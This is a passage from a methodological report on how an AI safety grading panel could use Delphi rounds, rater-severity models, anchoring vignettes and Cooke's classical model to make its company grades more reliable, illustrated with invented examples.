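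Evidence on Delphi is also fairly positive. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of independent judgments in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two, though many of these studies used students instead of experts. IDEA has also helped people predict which scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*. That task is closer to FLI's because it involves judging complicated documents, but the paper comes from people who helped develop IDEA.

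Feedback can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students in Zurich answered factual questions, and some saw other people's answers before revising their own. Those students gave more similar answers and grew more confident, but their collective error did not fall.

Peer review shows a similar pattern. As described earlier, discussion made reviewers on the same NIH panel agree much more closely, but separate panels still agreed no better than chance. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' final scores agreed hardly any more than their initial scores did. Separate panels have agreed better under the RAND/UCLA method. When Paul Shekelle and colleagues had separate panels rate the same medical cases in the 1990s, the panels' agreement on whether treatment was inappropriate had a kappa of about 0.5. The cases were far more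 specific than FLI's domains, which probably helped the panels agree.

### Two-round studies of AI risk

Researchers have already used these procedures to estimate AI risks. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues ran a small IDEA workshop for SaferAI, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Cybersecurity experts estimated the probability that a criminal group would create working malware with help from an AI model that could solve a given hacking puzzle. The researchers told them the probability without AI was 25%.

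The experts worked in two separate groups, and the researchers published the estimates from both rounds. These are the results for the second of five puzzles:

| | First estimates | Second estimates | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 35%, 40%, 42%, 55% | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 43.0% to 41.5% |
| Group B | 25.1%, 27%, 30% | 27%, 28%, 28% | 27.4% to 27.7% |

The range of estimates halved in Group A and shrank from 4.9 points to 1 in Group B. But the gap between the two groups' averages fell only from 15.6 points to 13.8. Anyone who saw only Group B's second estimates would think experts nearly agreed.

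Each group had converged on its own argument. Group A thought a model that could solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought isolated puzzles reveal little about real attacks, which are messier. With only seven people, the split could be partly luck, but it is a reason not to treat agreement within one panel as proof that another panel would agree.

Some misunderstandings also went unnoticed during the workshop. Murray and colleagues had to exclude two experts after later conversations confirmed that they had misinterpreted the question. The groups had only five minutes to discuss each puzzle, which the researchers list as a limitation.

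Delphi studies can be much larger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. Among other things, the experts rated how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and AI developers, are to 24 risks. The researchers defined consensus as 90% of the ratings falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale.

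The experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The consensus rule doesn't explain this difference, because it is easier to satisfy in the middle of the scale, where three of the five possible ratings count as close to the median, than at the top, where only two do.

If FLI's reviewers are similar, they will disagree most about companies with middling grades, so FLI should discuss companies like Google DeepMind and Meta before Mistral.

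### A rubric made for this kind of grading

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest using Delphi to grade AI companies' safety frameworks. They propose seven separate grades:

| Criterion | Question for the grader |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? |
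| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| Compliance | Is the company likely to keep them? |
| Empowerment | Do the staff responsible have enough resources and autonomy? |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? |

The grades are A, B, C, D, E and F, with no pluses or minuses. An A means any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means almost every part needs work.

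The paper that introduced the rubric suggests three ways to use it. The simplest is a survey, ideally of more than 20 experts. The second is a Delphi study, in which experts would fill in the same survey, read an anonymous summary of the grades and reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades if they wished. The third is an audit, in which the graders could see confidential documents and interview staff.

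Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung warn that Delphi takes a lot of time and coordination, which can lead to low response rates. Participants may also follow the leading experts instead of the best arguments.

They advise against a single overall grade, because a framework that fails on credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got an A for everything else. For anyone who still wants one, they sketch a formula that multiplies together the weighted scores for three groups of criteria. As written, the weights wouldn't affect the ranking, because they scale every company's score by the same factor. To make one group matter more, the weights would have to be exponents.

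There seems to be no published set of grades based on this rubric. Stelling and colleagues, who used their own criteria, list it as a proposal that its authors did not apply. But the rubric could help FLI's reviewers discuss a case like Anthropic's revised policy. A reviewer who liked the extra detail could reward it under transparency, while one who disliked the weaker promise to pause could give a lower grade for credibility.

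### One FLI domain in two rounds

Suppose five reviewers grade nine companies on Governance and Accountability. A two-round procedure could work like this:

1. Each reviewer privately grades every company and writes two or three sentences of reasons.
2. A facilitator sends the reviewers all the grades and reasons, without names.
3. The reviewers discuss the three companies with the widest gaps between grades.
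4. Each reviewer privately grades all nine companies again, and may leave any grade unchanged.
5. FLI uses the second-round averages as the official scores, and publishes the averages and the pooled standard deviation for both rounds.

Here are invented grades for the three companies they discuss:

| Company | First round | Average | Second round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | B+, B, B, B-, D | 2.60 (C+) | B+, B, B, B-, B- | 2.94 (B-) |
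| Company 2 | B, B-, D+, D, D | 1.80 (C-) | C, C, C-, C-, D+ | 1.74 (C-) |
| Company 3 | A-, B+, C, D, D | 2.20 (C) | A-, B, C, D, D | 2.14 (C) |

A reviewer gives Company 1 a D, thinking it has no whistleblowing policy. The other reviewers point out where the policy appears in the grading sheet, and the first reviewer changes the D to a B-. This correction raises the company's published letter grade.

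The reviewers interpreted the question differently for Company 2, which has no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Two treated this as a clean record and three as a lack of evidence, much as FLI's real reviewers did in 2026. After discussion, the panel's reviewers agree that it should count neither for nor against the company, and their grades move towards the middle. The letter grade stays the same but depends less on who was on the panel.

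The reviewers agree on all the facts about Company 3, which has an excellent legal structure but has also enforced agreements that stop former employees from criticising it. They still disagree about which matters more, so discussion hardly changes the grades.

Across the three companies, the pooled standard deviation falls from 1.06 to 0.73. Company 3 accounts for about 90% of the variance that remains.

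FLI could also adapt the RAND/UCLA test for disagreement. With five reviewers, it might call a grade disputed if at least two reviewers give a B- or higher and at least two give a D+ or lower. Company 2's grade would be disputed after the first round but not the second. Company 3's grade would be disputed after both rounds, and FLI could publish it as "C (disputed)" with a sentence explaining why.

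### How much time would it take?

Reviewers already read the evidence and grade it once. The extra work for one domain might look like this, although the times are only rough guesses:

| Task | Extra time per reviewer |
|---|---|
| Writing reasons for nine companies | 1.5 hours |
| Reading the other reviewers' grades and reasons | 0.5 hours |
| Discussing three companies for 30 minutes each | 1.5 hours |
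| Grading again | 0.5 hours |
| Total | 4 hours |

A reviewer who graded all six domains would need an extra 24 hours. With five graders per domain, the panel would spend 120 hours, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. Limiting the second round to the two most disputed domains would cut the total to about 40 hours, plus the time to write reasons in the other four.

The schedule could be a bigger problem than the hours. The Great Barrier Reef study took five weeks, while FLI sent out its 2026 evidence on 3 June and published the results in July. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which involved nine experts, reports that the process takes weeks or months.

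Some reviewers might also drop out. In the reef study, 24% withdrew after the first round, mostly because of other commitments. At that rate, FLI would lose one or two of its seven reviewers. Hemming and colleagues found that including the first-round estimates of people who had withdrawn made the group averages slightly less accurate. But dropping those grades would change FLI's panel halfway through, so FLI should decide before grading starts whether to keep them.

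### Pressure to conform

Reviewers might change their grades just because they are outnumbered. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* warns that this can happen even when answers are anonymous, and that people may rely too heavily on early results instead of judging the evidence for themselves. Anonymity would also be hard to maintain on FLI's panel, because several members have strong public views and colleagues might recognise their arguments.

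Participants in the reef study showed little sign of conformity. They changed a median of three best guesses out of 13, and the researchers thought people were more inclined to stick to their first answers. But the participants were discussing questions such as starfish counts anonymously by email, so they had little reason to fear looking foolish. An academic who defends a generous grade for an AI company in front of well-known colleagues risks more embarrassment, so a written discussion would be safer than a call.

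The facilitator could also influence the grades by choosing which disagreements to discuss and how to summarise each side. Ideally, the facilitator wouldn't work for FLI, which campaigns on AI policy. If a facilitator presented one reviewer's opinion as the panel's, as FLI did in its 2026 key findings, the other reviewers might move their grades towards a consensus that didn't exist. The facilitator could avoid this by passing on every comment unedited.

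Discussion also makes it harder to calculate a margin of error, because the standard error is reliable only if reviewers make their errors independently. For Company 1, the standard error falls from 0.41 in the first round to 0.11 in the second. Part of that improvement is real, because a reviewer corrected a factual mistake. But reviewers may also share new mistakes after a discussion. If there was a right answer in the SaferAI workshop, at least one of the two groups must have done so. FLI should therefore estimate reliability from the first-round grades, even if it uses the second-round averages as the official scores.

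### Disagreements about values

The evidence for IDEA comes from questions of fact, and Hemming and colleagues note that structured protocols restrict experts to such questions. Graders also face questions of values, such as how much a developer's good legal structure should make up for silencing former employees, and holding a second round is no reason to expect more accurate answers to those.

If reviewers keep going until they agree on such a question, the result may depend mostly on who was in the majority. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes medical trials should measure, describes a related problem in Delphi studies. When organisers combine patients' and doctors' answers, they hide differences between the two groups, and the final list of outcomes depends on how many of each were on the panel.

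In the second round, FLI could ask each reviewer whether the remaining gap in Company 3's grades is about facts or priorities. FLI can look for more evidence if the reviewers disagree about facts. If they disagree about priorities, it can publish their competing reasons, and readers who care most about whistleblowers can give more weight to the D grades.

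## Can differences between strict and lenient reviewers be corrected statistically?

FLI's reviewers don't all grade the same domains, so a domain can get low grades just because strict reviewers graded it. Statistical methods can correct for this if enough reviewers grade the same things, but they can't establish whose standard is right.

### How strict reviewers can make a domain look weak

In this invented example, three companies are equally good in two domains. Reviewer 1 grades both domains. Reviewer 2 grades only Risk Assessment and always grades one letter higher. Reviewer 3 grades only Existential Safety and always grades one letter lower.

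| | Risk Assessment: Reviewer 1 | Risk Assessment: Reviewer 2 | Existential Safety: Reviewer 1 | Existential Safety: Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | B | A | B | C |
| Company 2 | C | B | C | D |
| Company 3 | D | C | D | F |
| Average | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The one reviewer who graded both domains gave the same grades in each, but the average is 2.5 for Risk Assessment and 1.5 for Existential Safety. Anyone who saw only these averages would think the companies were a full letter grade worse at Existential Safety.

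Comparisons between companies and the overall ranking still hold, because Company 1 leads Company 2 by 1.0 in both domains. But if Reviewer 2 skipped Company 1, that company's Risk Assessment score would fall from 3.5 to 3.0 even though its practices were the same. Gaps between companies also shrink at the bottom of the scale, because a very strict reviewer might give both a mediocre company and a terrible one an F.

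One of the Future of Life Institute's key findings in 2026 is that Existential Safety is the industry's weakest domain. The nine companies' published letter grades average about 0.4 in that domain, compared with 0.97 in Governance and Accountability, the next lowest. The gap is wider among the top three companies, at 1.2 compared with 2.2.

Severity alone probably can't explain a gap that large. In the NeurIPS reviews described earlier, severity accounted for about 16% of the disagreement between reviewers. If the same is true of FLI's panel, and grades have the standard deviation of 0.8 assumed earlier, two separate groups of four reviewers would typically differ in average severity by only about 0.2 points. The finding is less certain if the people who grade Existential Safety are especially strict about that subject, which is plausible because FLI would naturally assign it to people who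 worry about it. The grades for Governance and Accountability and for Risk Assessment differ by only 0.02 points, so their order isn't meaningful.

### Estimating severity and quality together

A rater-effects model estimates how good each company is and how strict each reviewer is from the same set of grades. The best-known version is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and AI models that rated summaries of texts. With companies in place of summaries, the equation is:

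log(P(c + 1) ÷ P(c)) = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c

P(c) is the probability that a reviewer gives grade c, and P(c + 1) is the probability of the next grade up. The other terms are:

- θᵢ is the quality of company i.
- ρᵣ is the severity of reviewer r.
- δ_d is how hard it is to get a high grade in domain d.
- τ_c is how hard it is to move from grade c to the next one.

Suppose a reviewer of average severity (ρ = 0) is equally likely to give a company a C or a B. For a stricter reviewer with ρ = 1, the odds of a B over a C fall from 1 to about 0.37. When choosing between these two grades, this reviewer would give the B 27% of the time.

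Fitting the full model takes software, but a simpler version can be solved by hand. It treats each grade as a number:

Grade = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d

The model needs a fixed zero point, because adding 1 to every company's quality and every reviewer's severity would leave the predicted grades unchanged. *DRIVE-T* (2025), which uses the many-facet model to develop a test of how well people read charts, sets the average severity and the average task difficulty to zero. The same rule gives a solution for the example above:

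1. In Risk Assessment, Reviewer 2's grades are 1.0 higher than Reviewer 1's, so ρ₂ = ρ₁ − 1.
2. In Existential Safety, Reviewer 3's grades are 1.0 lower than Reviewer 1's, so ρ₃ = ρ₁ + 1.
3. The three severities must add up to zero, so ρ₁ = 0, ρ₂ = −1 and ρ₃ = 1.
4. Adding each reviewer's severity back to his or her grades turns every column into B, C, D. Both domains now average 2.0.

The correction depends on Reviewer 1's grades for Existential Safety. Without them, the data would fit equally well whether Reviewer 3 was strict or the companies were really worse in that domain.

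The correction also depends on Reviewer 1 being equally strict in both domains. If Reviewer 1 were a full letter grade stricter about Existential Safety, the model would wrongly attribute the lower grades to the companies. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) describes a more flexible model in which a rater's severity can vary by item and by the subject being rated. This is more realistic, but it doesn't solve FLI's problem, because once severity can vary by domain, we can't tell from grades alone whether a domain's low grades come from strict reviewers or from companies' weak practices.

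FLI has little data for either model. With four graders per domain, it would have 216 grades. If the model allows each company a separate quality in each domain, it has to estimate 54 qualities, plus the reviewers' severities and the steps between letter grades. Mignemi and colleagues note that it is hard to draw conclusions about raters in general from a panel of about five. Their example of a small panel had 30 subjects and many items, whereas FLI has nine companies and six domains.

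The resulting estimates of severity would be rough. If two reviewers share one domain, and all of the assumed standard deviation comes from their opinions of particular companies, the standard error of the difference in their severity is:

0.8 × √(2 ÷ 9) = 0.38

With three shared domains, it falls to 0.22. FLI could detect that one reviewer is a full letter stricter than another, but correcting for a difference of 0.3 could easily do more harm than good. Grades in Existential Safety would be especially uninformative about reviewers' severity, because six of the nine companies received an F in 2026 and even the strictest reviewer can't give a lower grade.

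A high δ for Existential Safety could mean that companies neglect the subject, or that FLI's definition of a good strategy is unusually demanding. Even a perfect correction for reviewers' strictness could not distinguish the two, because both would lower every reviewer's grades.

### Grading the same invented company

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented case that every reviewer grades alongside the real ones. Because all the reviewers see the same facts, differences in the grades they give the vignette mostly reflect how they use the scale.

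For Safety Frameworks, FLI could describe an invented company with a published framework, vague thresholds and a named officer in charge, but no outside audit. If one reviewer gives both this company and Meta a B-, and another gives both a D+, their grades for Meta are 1.4 points apart, yet they agree that Meta is about as good as the invented company. FLI could then treat most of the gap as a difference in how strictly they grade.

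Each domain would need two or three vignettes at different levels, since a reviewer may be strict about what earns a B but lenient about what avoids an F. A vignette about an excellent company would be particularly useful, because no real company has come close to an A overall and nobody knows how much the panel would require for one.

Vignettes also solve the overlap problem with little extra work. Reviewers don't need to know anything about a company to grade a one-page description, so everyone could grade the vignettes in all six domains, including those they don't normally cover. If the Existential Safety graders gave that domain's vignettes much lower grades than the rest of the panel did, FLI would know that they were strict about that subject in particular. The rater-effects model can't detect this from the existing grades.

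Having the panel grade the same vignettes in each edition would show whether its standards had changed. This would be quicker than regrading old evidence, and knowledge of later events couldn't affect the result because the companies in the vignettes are invented.

The method assumes that people judge invented companies as they judge real ones. A reviewer who distrusts OpenAI because of its past behaviour has no such reason to distrust an invented company, so a vignette wouldn't detect that kind of severity. Reviewers may also interpret the same description differently, particularly if it is short and they fill in the gaps themselves.

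### The V-Dem measurement model

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, combines these ideas on a much larger scale. More than 4,200 experts rate aspects of government in countries around the world, such as freedom from political killings, which they rate from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). About five experts rate each country in each year, and most rate only one country, so V-Dem has the same problem across countries that FLI has across domains.

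Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe the method. It rests on two assumptions about how an expert arrives at a rating. The expert perceives the true situation with some error, and then converts that perception into a category using personal thresholds, since one person's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly". The probability that expert r chooses category k is:

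P(k) = F((τᵣ,ₖ − z) ÷ σᵣ) − F((τᵣ,ₖ₋₁ − z) ÷ σᵣ)

Here z is the true value, τᵣ,ₖ is the expert's upper threshold for category k, σᵣ is the typical size of the expert's errors, and F is the cumulative distribution of those errors. A strict expert has high thresholds, and an unreliable one has a large σᵣ.

V-Dem then estimates all of these values in several steps:

1. It collects ratings that link countries. Some experts rate a second country over a long period, others rate several countries for a single year, and since 2016 V-Dem has also asked experts to rate vignettes.
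2. It starts from the average raw rating, giving more weight to experts who said they were confident. In effect, it assumes at first that everyone uses the scale in the same way.
3. It assumes that experts on the same country have similar thresholds, and that each country's average thresholds are fairly close to the world average. This helps where few ratings link a country to the rest.
4. It adjusts the thresholds, reliabilities and country values to fit the ratings, and produces 1,800 plausible values for each country and period. The median is the published estimate, and a range containing 68% of the values is the published interval.

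Reliable experts count for more. If m is the starting estimate, ỹᵣ is what expert r perceived, and βᵣ is 1 ÷ σᵣ, then the estimate, given those perceptions and reliabilities, centres on:

(m + Σ βᵣỹᵣ) ÷ (1 + Σ βᵣ)

For example, suppose the starting estimate is 0, a reliable expert (β = 2) perceives 1.0, and a less reliable one (β = 0.5) perceives −0.5. The resulting estimate is 0.5, while a simple average of the two perceptions would be 0.25.

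This weighting would be risky for FLI. Since there are no known answers, the only sign of an expert's reliability is how well their ratings fit the other experts' ratings. A reviewer who saw a real problem that the other six had missed could look unreliable and lose influence.

The evidence on whether the model works comes largely from simulations, in which researchers invent the true values, add expert errors and check how well each method recovers the truth. Marquardt and Pemstein (2021), in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, found that a simple average did about as well as models like V-Dem's when experts made small errors, but the models did better when errors were large. The median did poorly in most of the simulations, as did models that didn't group experts with similar backgrounds. The median's poor results are a reason for FLI to be cautious about using it. Pemstein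 is the V-Dem model's main developer. Simulations can also show only whether a method works when experts err in the ways the researchers assumed.

Some versions of the correction have also failed on real data. When Pemstein and colleagues tried one that linked each year's score to the previous year's, Germany's high postwar scores raised its scores for the Holocaust years, even though every expert had put those years in the lowest category. In another version, the Netherlands' estimated freedom from political killings dropped in 2013, when all its raters agreed that there were none. The researchers rejected both versions because they already knew what the answers should look like. FLI would find such errors much harder to spot, because nobody knows what Anthropic's grade should be.

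FLI could copy two of V-Dem's practical solutions. New experts used to rate only recent years, and V-Dem worried that differences in their standards would look like changes in the countries. It now also asks them to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, and their ratings have since been closer to those of the original experts. V-Dem also tests its vignettes, and in 2018 it replaced about a fifth of them because experts disagreed too much about how to rank them. Response rates among returning experts have often approached 80%.

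FLI should be more careful about copying V-Dem's use of intervals. V-Dem's *Methodology* advises readers that a difference is not due to measurement error if two intervals don't overlap. This is a fairly weak test with 68% intervals, because the intervals of two equally good countries would fail to overlap about 16% of the time if their errors were independent and equally large. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would count as real under this rule with the most optimistic standard error, 0.16, although it would not be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

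### Cooke's classical model

The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991, adjusts for experts' accuracy rather than their severity. Experts answer test questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and those who do well get more weight on the questions the panel was set up to answer.

For each test question, an expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Calibration measures how well the results match those percentages. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula:

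T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ)

N is the number of questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in bin k, and pₖ is the share that should have fallen there. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, so 1 is the best possible score.

Suppose there are 20 questions. If an expert's bins contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values, T is 0 and the calibration score is 1. If they contain 4, 6, 6 and 4, the expert was overconfident, because eight true values fell outside the expert's ranges when only two should have. T is then 12.4, and the score is about 0.006.

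An expert could be well calibrated just by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information, which is higher for narrower ranges:

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ ÷ rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the plausible range that bin k covers. If that range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 has an information score of 1.15, while one who answers 10, 50 and 90 has a score of 0.04.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, and is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. If both experts passed the cut-off, and the overconfident one always gave the narrow ranges while the well-calibrated one always gave the wide ranges, the well-calibrated expert would get about 84% of the weight. Calibration affects the weight most because it can vary by a factor of a thousand or more.

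There is some evidence that the scores measure expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens at a technical training institution, in which teachers scored significantly better than students on both calibration and information for technical questions. The same paper criticises comparisons that favoured Cooke's weights over equal weights, because the researchers judged the results with Cooke's own formula, on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

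A fairer test is to set the weights with some questions and check them on others. With this kind of test, Robert Clemen found no significant advantage over equal weights in 2008, but Abigail Colson and Cooke found one in a larger set of studies in 2017.

Another weakness Calleo identifies is that the formula treats the test questions as independent. If they are about similar things, one surprise can make an expert wrong on many of them at once. In simulations with related questions, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies with 18 to 21 questions each, the questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo also reanalysed 45 published studies. If their questions carried 20% to 50% less information than the same number of independent ones, more than 5% of the total weight would move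 between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies.

### Test questions for AI safety reviewers

Cooke's method works best when the test questions closely resemble the real ones. For example, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) tested experts on past changes in food prices and then asked them about future ones. FLI can't test its reviewers this way because no past grade is known to be correct.

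It could ask about facts that will become public later. For example, how many days after releasing its next model will xAI publish the system card? What will Mistral's next model score on HELM Safety? How many of the 35 survey questions will Google DeepMind answer in the next edition? These questions are relevant and their answers can be checked, but the answers would be related. If competition made the whole industry more secretive, a reviewer who hadn't expected that would be wrong about most companies.

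A reviewer who accurately predicts what companies will do probably understands them, which is useful to know. But predicting that a company will publish its test results is different from judging whether the tests are adequate, and an excellent forecaster could still have an unreasonable idea of what deserves a B. Weighting reviewers by forecasting accuracy also wouldn't correct for severity, since the best forecaster could be the strictest grader.

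Unequal weights would also make a small panel effectively smaller. Two reviewers weighted 84% and 16% average out random error only about as well as 1.4 equally weighted reviewers. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the argument that assigning weights adds uncertainty, which equal weights avoid. FLI should keep equal weights unless it finds evidence that better forecasters are also better graders.

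### What FLI could do now

FLI already has the individual grades, so it could check its claim about Existential Safety without a statistical model by comparing that domain with each of the others, using only reviewers who graded both. There should be enough shared reviewers for some of these comparisons. For example, the estimates from the Winter 2025 decimals imply that at least three of the eight reviewers graded both Existential Safety and Governance and Accountability.

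FLI could also calculate how far each reviewer's grades are from the other reviewers' grades in each domain. A correction for general severity makes sense if a reviewer is about half a letter stricter in every domain, but not if they are strict in one domain and lenient in another. For the four reviewers who have served on every panel, FLI could combine the editions and use up to 180 company-domain combinations instead of 54, provided it checks that their standards haven't changed.

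Any correction should be partial, because some of the measured difference between two reviewers is chance. On the assumptions above, true differences in severity have a variance of about 0.20, and the error from a single shared domain has a variance of about 0.14. The share of the measured difference to correct is therefore:

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.14) ≈ 0.6

If one reviewer's grades averaged 0.5 higher than another's, FLI would correct for a difference of about 0.3. It should publish the corrected domain averages beside the original ones and leave the company rankings unchanged.

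Vignettes would require only a small change to the next edition. Two in each domain would add 12 grades per reviewer to the present maximum of 54. FLI could also present the companies in a different random order to each reviewer. Mignemi and colleagues point out that raters may compare each subject with the one before, so a mediocre company might get a lower grade if every reviewer reads about it right after Anthropic.
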